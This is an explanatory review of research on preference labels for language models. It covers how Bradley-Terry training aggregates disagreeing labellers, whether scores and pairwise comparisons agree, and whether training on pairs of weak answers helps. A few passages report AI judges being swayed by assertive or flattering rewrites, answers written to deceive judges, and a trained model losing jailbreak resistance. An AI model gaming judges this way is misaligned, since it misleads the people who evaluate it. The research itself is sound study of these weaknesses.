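Three of five labellers prefer answer A to B, three prefer A to C, and all five prefer B to C. A beats both rivals, but B has seven wins in total and A has six. A Bradley-Terry model therefore ranks B first. Its loss is lowest when the rewards predict as many wins for each answer as it has in the data, and because each pair appears equally often, the answer with the most wins must get the highest reward. The fitted rewards are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. With these rewards, the model predicts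 that A beats B only 42 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent of the labellers prefer A. Without C, A's reward would be 0.41 higher than B's.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests this example in a simulation. The trained policy almost always chose A when the only options were A and B, but almost always chose B once C was included. A penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point would make this change smaller. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy would choose B 51 per cent of the time, A 38 per cent and C 11 per cent.

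Whether B is the wrong winner depends on why the labellers disagree. If two of them checked the sources and found that A had invented one, B is probably the better answer, despite the majority's preference for A. B also has the advantage that nobody ranked it last. But if the two only dislike A's style, including C has made the majority's favourite lose, even though nobody ranked C first.

The Borda count is an old voting rule that orders candidates by how many rivals they beat across all voters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training in general orders answers the same way, given unlimited data, pairs chosen evenly at random and a reward model flexible enough to fit any rewards. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that the Borda count favours compromise candidates, which could help explain why trained models often produce safe, average answers.

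Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if labellers' errors are independent and equally spread for every answer, the fitted order matches the order of the answers' average values. With enough labels, random mistakes about close answers then cancel out. The order can go wrong when opinions vary more about some answers than others, even if the majority is right about every pair. Regression on scores would recover the average values, but only if the labellers shared a scale.

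Near-copies in a set can also change the result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that a chatbot's answers may be very similar to each other and that the Borda count is sensitive to duplicates. If the set above contained a second copy of C, B would have 12 wins to A's 9, and B's lead would grow from 1 to 3 even though the labellers' judgements of A and B had not changed.

The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences. The three who prefer A could rank B last, which would give A 6 wins, C 5 and B 4. Paid labellers who follow instructions have little reason to do this, but users who rate a chatbot's answers might.

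Later research has both softened and extended the criticism. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that training respects the majority on each pair if only one person labels each comparison. An answer that wins every comparison then has no recorded losses, so it ranks first. But the majority here is a single label, so the result depends on who judges each pair. If one of the five labellers were chosen at random for each pair, A would win both its comparisons only 36 per cent of the time, and B would win both of its comparisons 40 per cent of the time. In the remaining 24 per cent, A would beat B, B would beat C and C would beat A.

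Bradley-Terry training can rank one answer above another even when every labeller prefers the second, according to work by Ge and colleagues (2024) described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). This result concerns reward models that can only add up a fixed set of features, each with its own weight. Large neural networks are much less restricted, so this is a weaker objection to them.

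### Choosing one favourite from a larger set

A different problem arises when labellers only pick their favourite from three or more answers. The usual model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option doesn't change the relative odds of choosing between the others. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is unrealistic. Suppose half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. If the options are "dog", "cat" and "feline", the dog lovers all choose "dog", while the cat lovers split evenly between the other two. Under the model, adding "feline" should leave the odds between "dog" and "cat" equal, but "dog" now gets twice as many votes as "cat".

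The same split can make the less popular kind of answer look best. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer detailed answers, 40 per cent prefer short ones, and a set contains two detailed answers and one short one. Each detailed answer gets 30 per cent of the votes and the short one gets 40 per cent, so the short answer's fitted reward is 0.29 higher. If labellers compared just one detailed answer with one short one, the detailed answer's reward would be 0.41 higher.

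Xu and colleagues tested this with answers to "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also labelled the answers, in place of humans, and chose a GPT-4 answer about 70 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70 per cent of test cases. Another, trained on sets of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, did so less than half the time. Xu and colleagues report results for only this prompt, although they say that others gave similar results.

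They also say that the flaw is not pronounced when developers train on ordinary pairs. Breaking each choice into pairs may therefore help, though they warn that this could have flaws of its own. A project is more exposed to the flaw if it asks labellers for the best of four answers, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and fits that choice directly. If three of four poor answers share the same approach, the fourth may win only because the other three split the vote.

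### What best-of-n selection does to the comparisons

When developers pair the best of n sampled answers with the worst or a random other one, a larger n gives better chosen answers but not necessarily better data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that the quality of the data also depends on which answers are compared.

They first consider a simplified version in which the rejected answer is an independent sample from the same model. The learned rewards then have the correct order, and the gap between two answers y and y′ is roughly

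n · ln(F(y) / F(y′)),

where F(y) is the share of the model's answers to that prompt that are no better than y. If y is at least as good as 80 per cent of the answers and y′ as good as 40 per cent, each extra candidate adds about 0.69 to the gap. Larger gaps make it less likely that the reward model puts the two in the wrong order when it has little data.

As in reward collapse, the gaps between rewards don't depend on how good the answers are or how much they differ in quality. Each reward reflects only the answer's rank among the model's own attempts at that prompt.

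A larger n also leaves fewer comparisons between the model's weaker answers. Both answers in a pair come from the worse half of the model's answers only if all n candidates do, which happens 25 per cent of the time with two candidates, 6 per cent with four and 0.4 per cent with eight. Pukdee and colleagues find that the reward model then learns less about how middling answers compare. But if all of the model's answers to a prompt are poor, both answers in every pair are poor, whatever n is.

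These two effects oppose each other. In a test with artificial data, larger sets gave better results when there were few pairs, but sets of two did at least as well once there were 8,192 pairs or more. With real prompts and answers from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, larger sets again helped when pairs were scarce, and sets of two did as well but no better as the data grew. There, 2,048 pairs from sets of 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs from sets of two, but the sets of two needed half as many generated answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend larger sets when labels are scarce and smaller ones when labels are cheap.

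Adding weaker answers can improve a reward model. On a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues got the largest improvement by sampling more of the low-scoring answers, while sampling more of the high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy. They attribute this to mediocre answers, which fall between harmful and acceptable ones and so widen the learned gap between them. On maths problems, adding more high-scoring answers also reduced accuracy, but so did including too many medium-quality ones.

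The theory assumes that the best candidate is always identified correctly, and the tests on real prompts used another reward model's judgements. People would make more mistakes with close answers. If they picked a winner from the four answers with rewards of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the rejected answer was drawn at random from the other three, only 58 per cent of the pairs would be in the right order. With rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the figure would be 83 per cent.

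## Experiments that ask raters for both scores and rankings

When raters both score and compare the same answers, researchers can check whether the order implied by the scores matches the comparisons. The two often disagree, mostly because one format produces a tie where the other produces a winner. These experiments mainly used answers of decent quality, so they are only indirect evidence about poor ones.

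### Scores and comparisons of the same answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model. They sampled five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, scored each answer on its own from 1 to 7 and separately chose the better answer in each pair. It judged every pair in both orders, and if its choice changed with the order, Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie.

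They also hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 500 of the pairs. Four workers compared each pair, and four scored each of the 1,000 answers separately. The comparison form included an option for equally good or bad answers, which workers were to use sparingly.

A pair counted as consistent if the scores and the comparison gave the same result, whether a win for one answer or a tie. Of the pairs that humans judged, 40.6 per cent were consistent, as were 42 per cent of the about 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 judged. The table shows all the human results as percentages of the 500 pairs.

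| | Comparison: tie | Comparison: first answer wins | Comparison: second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: tie | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 |
| Scores: first answer higher | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| Scores: second answer higher | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 |

Scores and comparisons produced opposite winners in only 14 per cent of pairs. In another 45 per cent, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66 per cent of the time, while guessing would give about 50 per cent. GPT-3.5's results were similar, with opposite winners in 9 per cent of pairs and a tie under only one format in 49 per cent.

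So outright contradictions are less common than the headline figure suggests, but the agreement is still weak. If the workers' scores and comparisons had been unrelated, with the same proportions of ties and wins, they would still have matched on about 33 per cent of pairs. A developer turning the scores into chosen and rejected answers for training would also have to discard the 57 per cent of GPT-3.5's pairs that were tied by score.

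One group of 13 workers gave the scores and another group of 13 made the comparisons, so some of the human disagreement comes from differences between workers. Bansal and colleagues found that one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7 per cent of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Under the same rule, the scores and comparisons in the table agree 63.1 per cent of the time (40.6 plus half of 45). Disagreement between the two formats was therefore about as common as disagreement between workers using the same format. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the table combines the labels of three workers on each side, which should remove some of the individual differences. The format therefore probably still had some effect of its own.

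GPT-3.5 gave both the scores and the rankings, so differences between people can't explain its inconsistency. In a smaller test, the stronger GPT-4 was inconsistent on 50 per cent of pairs.

Bansal and colleagues tried a third format, in which raters saw two answers together and scored both from 1 to 7. The resulting order differed from the order based on separate scores in 58 per cent of 500 pairs. Seeing the answers side by side therefore seems to change raters' judgements even when they give scores.

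### Close answers and different criteria

The inconsistent pairs were closer in quality. Where the human scores for two answers differed, the gap averaged 1.58 points if the higher-scored answer also won the comparison and 1.28 if it lost. For GPT-3.5, the averages were 1.22 and 1.12. Because GPT-3.5 scored in whole numbers, averages this low mean that most of the gaps were one point, the smallest possible. The workers who compared the answers were also more evenly split on inconsistent pairs, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for answers close in quality.

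But raters also used different criteria in the two formats. Bansal and colleagues asked some workers to explain their labels, including for a pair of poor answers to an instruction that asked for a fill-in-the-blank question. The question had to be 15 to 30 words long, include the word "peeling" and mention each of two people only once. Neither answer contained a blank. Two of three workers preferred the second answer, one because it made more sense and the other because the first was boring. Other workers scored the first answer 4, 4 and 5 because it followed some of the rules, and the second 2, 1 and 2 because it broke nearly all of them.

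The answer that won the comparison therefore had a much lower score. More labellers might not resolve this, because the workers who compared the answers cared about how well they were written, while those who scored them checked whether they followed the instructions. Bansal and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Effects on the trained model

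To see whether the difference mattered, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new prompts. Human workers judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When they compared the answers directly, Alpaca won 33.9 per cent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 per cent with the one trained on scores and 45.1 per cent with the one trained on comparisons.

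When workers scored the answers separately instead, the advantage of comparisons disappeared. Training on scores raised Alpaca's win rate by 5 points, compared with 4.3 points for training on comparisons. With 553 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about 4 points in either direction, so the two methods were effectively equal.

The same pattern appeared when Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on the answers that each reward model had picked, although the differences were small. When GPT-3.5 compared answers directly, the model based on comparisons won 43.3 per cent of the time and the one based on scores won 42.0 per cent. When GPT-3.5 scored the answers instead, the model based on comparisons won 43.0 per cent of the time and the one based on scores won 44.0 per cent.

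The pattern persisted when Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into pairs and trained both reward models with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The model trained on score-based pairs did better when the judge gave scores (46 per cent against 42), and the model trained on comparisons did better when the judge compared answers (47.3 against 45). The training method therefore doesn't explain the pattern, and the labels themselves must have favoured different answers. The experiment can't show which labels were better, because it didn't measure quality independently of both formats.

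### Whether raters agree less about poor answers

The main limitation of the Bansal study is that few of its pairs can have consisted of two poor answers, because raters scored about 80 per cent of the answers above 4 out of 7. The study doesn't report consistency separately for those pairs, so it can't test the claim that labels become less reliable when every answer is bad.

A proper test would have the same people score and rank both poor and good sets of answers, with similar gaps in quality between the answers in each set. No published analysis of AI answers seems to compare rater agreement across quality levels for both formats, though one may exist. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data would make such an analysis possible because they include both kinds of label.

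The closest evidence comes from conversations between people. *Defining and Quantifying Conversation Quality in Spontaneous Interactions* (2020) reports that annotators agreed less in their ratings as the quality of a conversation fell. They never agreed well on poor conversations when rating the group as a whole, though they did agree on a small cluster of poor ones when rating individual participants' experience. This supports the claim that people score bad material inconsistently, but the annotators gave only ratings and might still have agreed on which of two poor conversations was better.

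People can disagree about whether a set contains a good answer. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots use what they remember about a user's preferences, two annotators checked the candidate replies. At least one annotator found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, but both agreed that there was none in only 20 of these. A project that discards sets with no good answer would therefore discard different sets depending on who checks them.

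### When the same people use both formats

Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the format, but they don't use poor answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on composition, brush technique and three other qualities. Five experts were assigned to each of three types of painting, and each expert rated paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Zhao and colleagues state that Bansal's study also used the same annotators for both formats, but the appendix to Bansal's study describes two separate groups.

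The experts' rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons than when they came from ratings. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher with comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality. Each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once on each quality, so the comparisons clearly had more data. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better when the number of judgements was equal.

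The advantage was smaller in a study of machine translation, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025). Professional translators marked the errors in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or only said which of two was better. In the first two formats, the number and severity of the errors determined the score. The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats, and the competing systems were of similar quality.

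The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

| | Errors marked separately | Errors marked side by side | Better translation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Asking translators only to choose the better translation hardly improved on separate scores. Marking errors side by side worked best, and the main reason seems to be that translators treated the same error more consistently. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked the same stretch of text in both 27 per cent of the time if they saw the translations separately, and 68 per cent of the time if they saw them side by side. For English to German, the figure rose from 45 to 79 per cent.

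This is direct evidence that separate scores can be inconsistent even when the same person gives them. If two poor answers share a fault, a rater may penalise one and miss the fault in the other. Showing raters the answers together reduces the problem and still produces scores. However, the separate judgements were made in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so the translators' habits may also have changed.

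Separate scores and simple choices gave the same result for 57 per cent of Chinese-to-English pairs and 54 per cent of English-to-German pairs, so scores and comparisons can often disagree even when the same people provide both. Agreement was higher than Bansal's 40.6 per cent, but the tasks and scales were very different, so the difference can't be attributed to using the same raters.

The number of ties also depends on the scale. Song and colleagues found ties in about 7 per cent of pairs when raters scored the errors in each translation separately, and in 16 to 19 per cent when they simply chose between the two. In *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (2024), crowdworkers judged how well answers to concerns about vaccines matched a reader's existing opinions. Scores from 1 to 5 produced ties in 19.5 per cent of pairs, and direct comparisons in 8.5 per cent. Two answers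 that differ slightly can get the same score on a whole-number scale, while a trivial mistake can be enough to give two translations different error scores.

The vaccine experiment randomly assigned workers to the two formats. Those who compared answers agreed on 57.3 per cent of labels, and those who scored them agreed on 44.2 per cent after their scores were converted into preferences. Scoring produced more ties, which explains part of the difference.

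Averages like these can hide large differences between raters. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) studied experts who judged long answers from AI research systems. Some experts' preferences matched their own scores much better than others' did. Experts agreed little with each other when several systems were of similar quality, but substantially more when the analysis covered only one strong, one middling and one weak system. An agreement rate therefore depends on the raters, the format and the answers a study includes.

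### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models to judge answers, and these judges show the same pattern. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 650 questions, each with an easy and a hard set of six answers. The easy sets came from six models of very different ability. The answers in the hard sets were much closer in quality because they all came from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a capable model.

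Each judge scored every answer twice and compared the answers in pairs. The table shows how often the answer with the higher average score also won the comparison.

| Judge | Easy sets | Hard sets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 46.2% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.1% | 20.2% |

Ties probably count as failures under this definition, because neither answer has the higher score, and they are more likely when answers are close. Rates below 50 per cent therefore don't necessarily mean that the wrong answer scored higher more often than guessing would have picked it.

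People also struggled with the hard sets. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers to 50 of the questions, showing each pair to different students in opposite orders. Their verdicts conflicted on 14.5 per cent of pairs from the easy sets and 33.2 per cent from the hard sets. A comparison took them 7.3 minutes on average in the easy sets and 10.4 minutes in the hard sets.

Raters' judgments were less consistent on the hard sets, which contained generally good answers, than on the easy sets, which included answers from very weak models. This supports the view that small quality gaps cause more inconsistency than low quality does. It doesn't rule out a separate effect of low quality, because no set consisted only of poor answers.

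Judges often choose a winner even when their own scores show almost no difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two answers' scores on a 10-point scale was 0.19 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The same models also had to pick a winner, and their choice often changed when they judged the pair again. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes a more serious conflict, in which the answer with the lower score wins the comparison.

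Some of this instability comes from changing criteria. Feng and colleagues had judges write down their criteria for a question once and then apply them to every pair of answers to it. Verdicts then conflicted 16 per cent less often when the order of the answers was reversed. A fixed list of criteria might also have helped in the "peeling" example, where some workers checked the instructions and others went by how the answers read.

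### Why consistency is not correctness

If one answer really is better but scores and comparisons favour different answers, at least one of the two results must be wrong, though the disagreement doesn't show which. Both can also be wrong when they agree. For example, a labeller who always prefers the longer answer will favour it in both scores and comparisons, even when it is worse.

Testing correctness requires knowing the right result in advance, so Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used format instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. They took answers that followed every instruction and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges, four open models, were supposed to consider only the instructions, so the original and rewritten answers should have tied. The models gave both answers the same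 score in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 per cent of direct comparisons.

Those ties could mean that the scale was too coarse, because answers that follow every instruction may all get the top score. So Tripathi and colleagues also paired a fully correct answer with one that broke one, two or three instructions. Raters usually identified the correct answer in both formats, especially when the other answer broke more instructions. Making the faulty answer more assertive made comparisons much less accurate, particularly when it broke only one or two instructions. The accuracy of the scores barely changed.

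In a separate test on ordinary chatbot questions, Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer in the same three ways. The judges changed their preference in about 35 per cent of cases when they compared answers, but in only 9 per cent when they scored them. This test had no known right result, so it shows only that the judges were easier to sway when comparing.

These results conflict with the usual argument for comparisons, and they could matter for poor answers. If two answers are equally wrong, a judge who has to pick one may choose the more confident answer, and training would then reward confidence. But the experiments with faulty answers always included a correct answer, so they don't show how often judges do this when both are wrong.

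Neither scoring nor comparison is more accurate in every case. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites earlier research in which surface features such as length and tone influenced comparisons more than scores, for both people and AI judges. It also cites evidence that answers written to deceive a judge are more likely to succeed when each answer is scored separately.

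Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those preferences must be wrong. When Feng and colleagues tested their 13 judges on 599 questions with known correct preferences, the judges that contradicted themselves more also made more mistakes, with a rank correlation of about 0.88.

But some inconsistencies do little harm. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that close pairs cause self-contradiction and disagreement with people, and that the comparisons behind most of the inconsistency are often the least important for recovering the overall ranking. A mistake that every labeller makes can do far more damage, and measuring consistency won't reveal it. If nobody notices that the source cited in tax answer A is made up, the scores and rankings can agree perfectly and still put A first.

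## Experiments that train language models on pairs of poor answers

Agreement between raters shows how reliable a label is, but not what a model learns from it. To find out whether rankings of weak answers are useful, researchers have to train a model on them and test it. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) ran a series of such experiments in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, where "delta" means the quality gap between two answers. They hypothesise that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer to a weaker one, even when neither is better than what the model can already write and imitating the preferred answer would make it worse.

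"Weak" here means weak compared with the model being trained. Such an answer can still be decent, so the experiments are limited evidence about sets where every answer is bad.

### Imitating weak answers or preferring them

Geng and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models. They planned to train two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, so they removed all answers from models that a public chatbot leaderboard rated close to or above the smaller Llama. They then trained each Llama with SFT on the chosen answers and, separately, with DPO on the full pairs.

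| | Before training | SFT on chosen answers | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, average of 8 benchmarks | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average of 8 benchmarks | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| The 8B model on following instructions (IFEval) | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
| The 8B model on coding (HumanEval+) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |

Both methods used the same chosen answers. Training the larger model to imitate them lowered its average score by 7.8 points, while training it to prefer them to worse answers raised the average by 0.6. That gain is small, and coding got slightly worse. The difference between the two methods is much larger, and it matters to any developer considering fine-tuning on the top answer in a ranking of poor ones.

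Some of the chosen answers may still have been better than what the Llama models would have written. To rule this out, Geng and colleagues used the 8B model's own answers to 50,000 prompts as the chosen answers and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. SFT on its own answers lowered the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 62.7, and DPO raised it to 64.3. When they reversed the pairs, training the model to prefer the 3B model's answers, the average fell to 63.2. The 1.1-point difference between the two DPO runs shows that the gain depended on which answers were preferred.

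### A direction without a stopping point

In another experiment, Geng and colleagues asked for answers with bold section headings and defined quality as the number of headings, which a program can count. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections per answer. The researchers then trained it on answers with fixed numbers of sections.

| Training | Bold sections per answer afterwards |
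|---|---|
| SFT on answers with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to another answer with 3 | 6.1 |

In the 3-over-2 pairs, the preferred answer had three sections and the other had two, both fewer than the model already wrote. SFT on the preferred answers reduced the model's section count, but DPO on the pairs raised it almost fourteenfold. DPO on the reversed pairs reduced the count to nearly zero, and pairs with equal counts barely changed it, so the effect came from which answer was preferred.

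An average of 81.1 sections scores very well by the chosen definition of quality, but the output is useless to a reader because the model had learned to make nearly every word a new heading. The pairs taught it that more sections are better, but not how many are enough, since the DPO loss contains no target of 3 sections. Because the answer with more sections is always preferred, the loss keeps falling as the model's preference for it grows, as with Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to a unanimous ranking. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model, or the end of training, limits the change. SFT pulls the model towards a particular example, although the 9-section result shows that it can overshoot too.

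The overshoot doesn't depend on the answers being poor, since pairs in which an answer with 9 sections is preferred to one with 8 would also contain no stopping point. But a developer who trains on poor answers is relying on the model to go beyond them, and the ranking doesn't show how far it should go. If labellers prefer tax answer A because it has one more warning than the others, the model should add warnings until the answer has enough, but the label doesn't show how many are enough.

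### A full training recipe from small models

Geng and colleagues next tried the method at a realistic scale. Tülu 3 is an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of them work. Its developers collected answers to about 271,000 prompts, many from models with around 70 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. The developers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs with DPO.

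Geng and colleagues kept the starting model and the prompts but replaced the answers. A small 3-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family wrote every chosen answer, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote every rejected one. No one judged the pairs, because the larger model's answer always counted as better. Training on these pairs raised the starting model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 after training on the original Tülu 3 data.

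The labels were noisy, but GPT-4o still agreed with the size rule on 80.5 per cent of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a score of 62.9. The answers weren't very bad. GPT-4o rated the chosen ones 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 in the original data. The 3B model had about the same benchmark average as the starting model, at 57.5, but scored much higher on difficult maths, at 63.1 against 31.2. Some of the improvement in maths may therefore have come from chosen answers that were better than the starting model's own.

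In a stricter test with a weaker pair of models, the 1.5B model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.5B model wrote the rejected ones. The trained model's average score still rose by 2.1 points to 59.3, although the 1.5B model averaged 11.4 points less than the model in training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the 1.5B model scored 66.2, while the trained model improved from 76.0 to 79.8.

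Preferred answers that are better on average can still be worse on a particular quality. Geng and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. The starting model scored 90.1. Training on the 3B-over-1.5B pairs reduced this to 74.7, below the 79.1 of the model trained on the original data. The 3B model was easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model learned this weakness from the pairs.

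### How poor the chosen answer can be

To separate the effect of the quality gap between answers from the effect of their overall quality, Geng and colleagues made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each model. Performance after DPO improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points on the five-point scale, then levelled off.

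The quality of the chosen answers had a weaker effect. With SFT, the model improved only if the answers came from a stronger model, and better answers always gave better results. With DPO, the best dataset for each model that wrote chosen answers produced a gain, even if that model was weaker than the one being trained. Better chosen answers helped until they were about as good as the trained model's own, and made little difference after that. DPO with chosen answers from the 3B model beat SFT on answers from the 72B model.

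The limit appeared with the 1.5B model's answers, which improved the trained model less than their gap predicted. Geng and colleagues conclude that the chosen answer must not be much worse than what the model can already write. This is plausible, but it rests on one generator, because no other model that wrote chosen answers was much weaker than the trained one. The experiments can't show where gains would disappear.

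### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method that sorts items into two classes. Each item is a list of d random numbers, and each classifier is a direction in d-dimensional space. The classifier puts items less than 90 degrees from its direction in one class and the rest in the other. Its error rate is the angle between its direction and the true one, divided by 180 degrees, so classifiers that are 80, 70 and 60 per cent accurate are 36, 54 and 72 degrees from the true direction.

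Suppose the 80 per cent classifier is a student that learns to prefer the 70 per cent teacher's labels to the 60 per cent teacher's. On average, each update moves the student in the direction of the stronger teacher minus the weaker one. Each teacher's component towards the truth is the cosine of its angle from the truth, which is 0.59 for the stronger teacher and 0.31 for the weaker. The difference therefore has a component of 0.28 towards the truth, and this component would be positive for any two teachers, however weak, if one was stronger than the other. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but in many dimensions the errors of randomly chosen teachers rarely point in the same direction as the student's. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs would improve this student.

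The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. If all the errors are at right angles to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at only about 80.2 per cent. With further training, the student approaches the direction of the difference between the teachers, which is only about 57 per cent accurate, worse than either teacher. Geng and colleagues describe a "sweet spot" in the length of training. As with the bold headings, following the direction helps only up to a point, and that point can't be found from the labels.

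The proof assumes normally distributed data, a straight boundary between the classes, a simplified loss and teachers whose errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models trained on similar text may well share errors. The most dangerous errors are those the student shares with the stronger teacher but not the weaker one, because training reinforces them.

The two-class setting is an even greater limitation for rankings of poor answers, because two wrong labels for the same item are always identical. Their effects cancel, so the student learns only from items that one teacher gets right and the other gets wrong. In this example, the student can still improve even though the preferred label is wrong on about 39 per cent of those items. The theorem therefore shows that weak teachers and frequent labelling mistakes need not prevent learning, but it doesn't cover two answers that are wrong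 in different ways.

### Pairs in which both answers are wrong

Yao and colleagues (2024), cited by Geng and colleagues, trained models to prefer a wrong answer that was closer to correct over one that was further off. This improved results on tasks such as knowledge puzzles and writing biographies, and labels from a GPT-4 judge worked best.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, studied maths problems, where a program can check most final answers. They first confirmed the contrast between SFT and DPO, using Nemotron-8B. SFT on solutions from a weaker 7B model made it worse, while DPO on pairs that ranked those solutions above a 3B model's made it better. DPO on pairs of solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, checked for correctness, improved it by a similar amount.

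The experiment used 3,500 problems, with solutions sampled from one smaller model, Nemotron-4B. These solutions were paired to make four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong answers. Nemotron-8B's average score on maths was about 71.1 per cent before training. Training it to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones raised the average most, to 73.0 per cent. Training it to prefer one incorrect solution to another still raised the average, but by the least, to 71.9 per cent.

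Whether the ranking produced the 0.8-point gain is less clear. Preferring incorrect solutions to correct ones also helped, which conflicts with the reversed-pair controls in Geng's study. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the useful signal comes from the quality of the reasoning, not the final answer. A wrong solution with nine sound steps and one arithmetic slip may be better to learn from than a lucky guess. But all the solutions came from the same model, so the pairs had no built-in quality gap like that between a large and a small model. Some of the gain may come from DPO training on maths solutions, however they are ranked. Ranking the same wrong answers at random would test this.

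Other results from the same study also suggest that reasoning quality matters. An AI judge scored the solutions in a separate set of pairs on five aspects of reasoning, such as whether each step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in these scores matched or beat training on all 16,500, and the gap in how well the steps followed was the most consistently useful for choosing pairs. A labeller who can judge the steps may therefore be able to usefully rank wrong answers that would tie if judged only by their final answers.

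### Adoption, and a challenge from 2026

At least one later open model adopted the method. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a preference-training stage based on delta learning. The developers took answers that were no longer useful for supervised fine-tuning, paired them with even worse ones, and trained the model to prefer the better answer in each pair. Olmo also comes from the Allen Institute for AI, so this adoption by close colleagues doesn't show that the practice is widespread.

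Other researchers have also found that training on pairs of answers from weaker models can improve a stronger one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on pairs from several families of weaker models. The best single pair of models raised its average by 4.7 points on reasoning and 3.0 on answering questions with a search tool. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers from one of the weaker models lowered its score on the search task. Training on the datasets from several pairs one after another made the model worse than no training, but training it separately on each dataset and merging the results raised its average by 6.8 points on reasoning and 7.3 on search.

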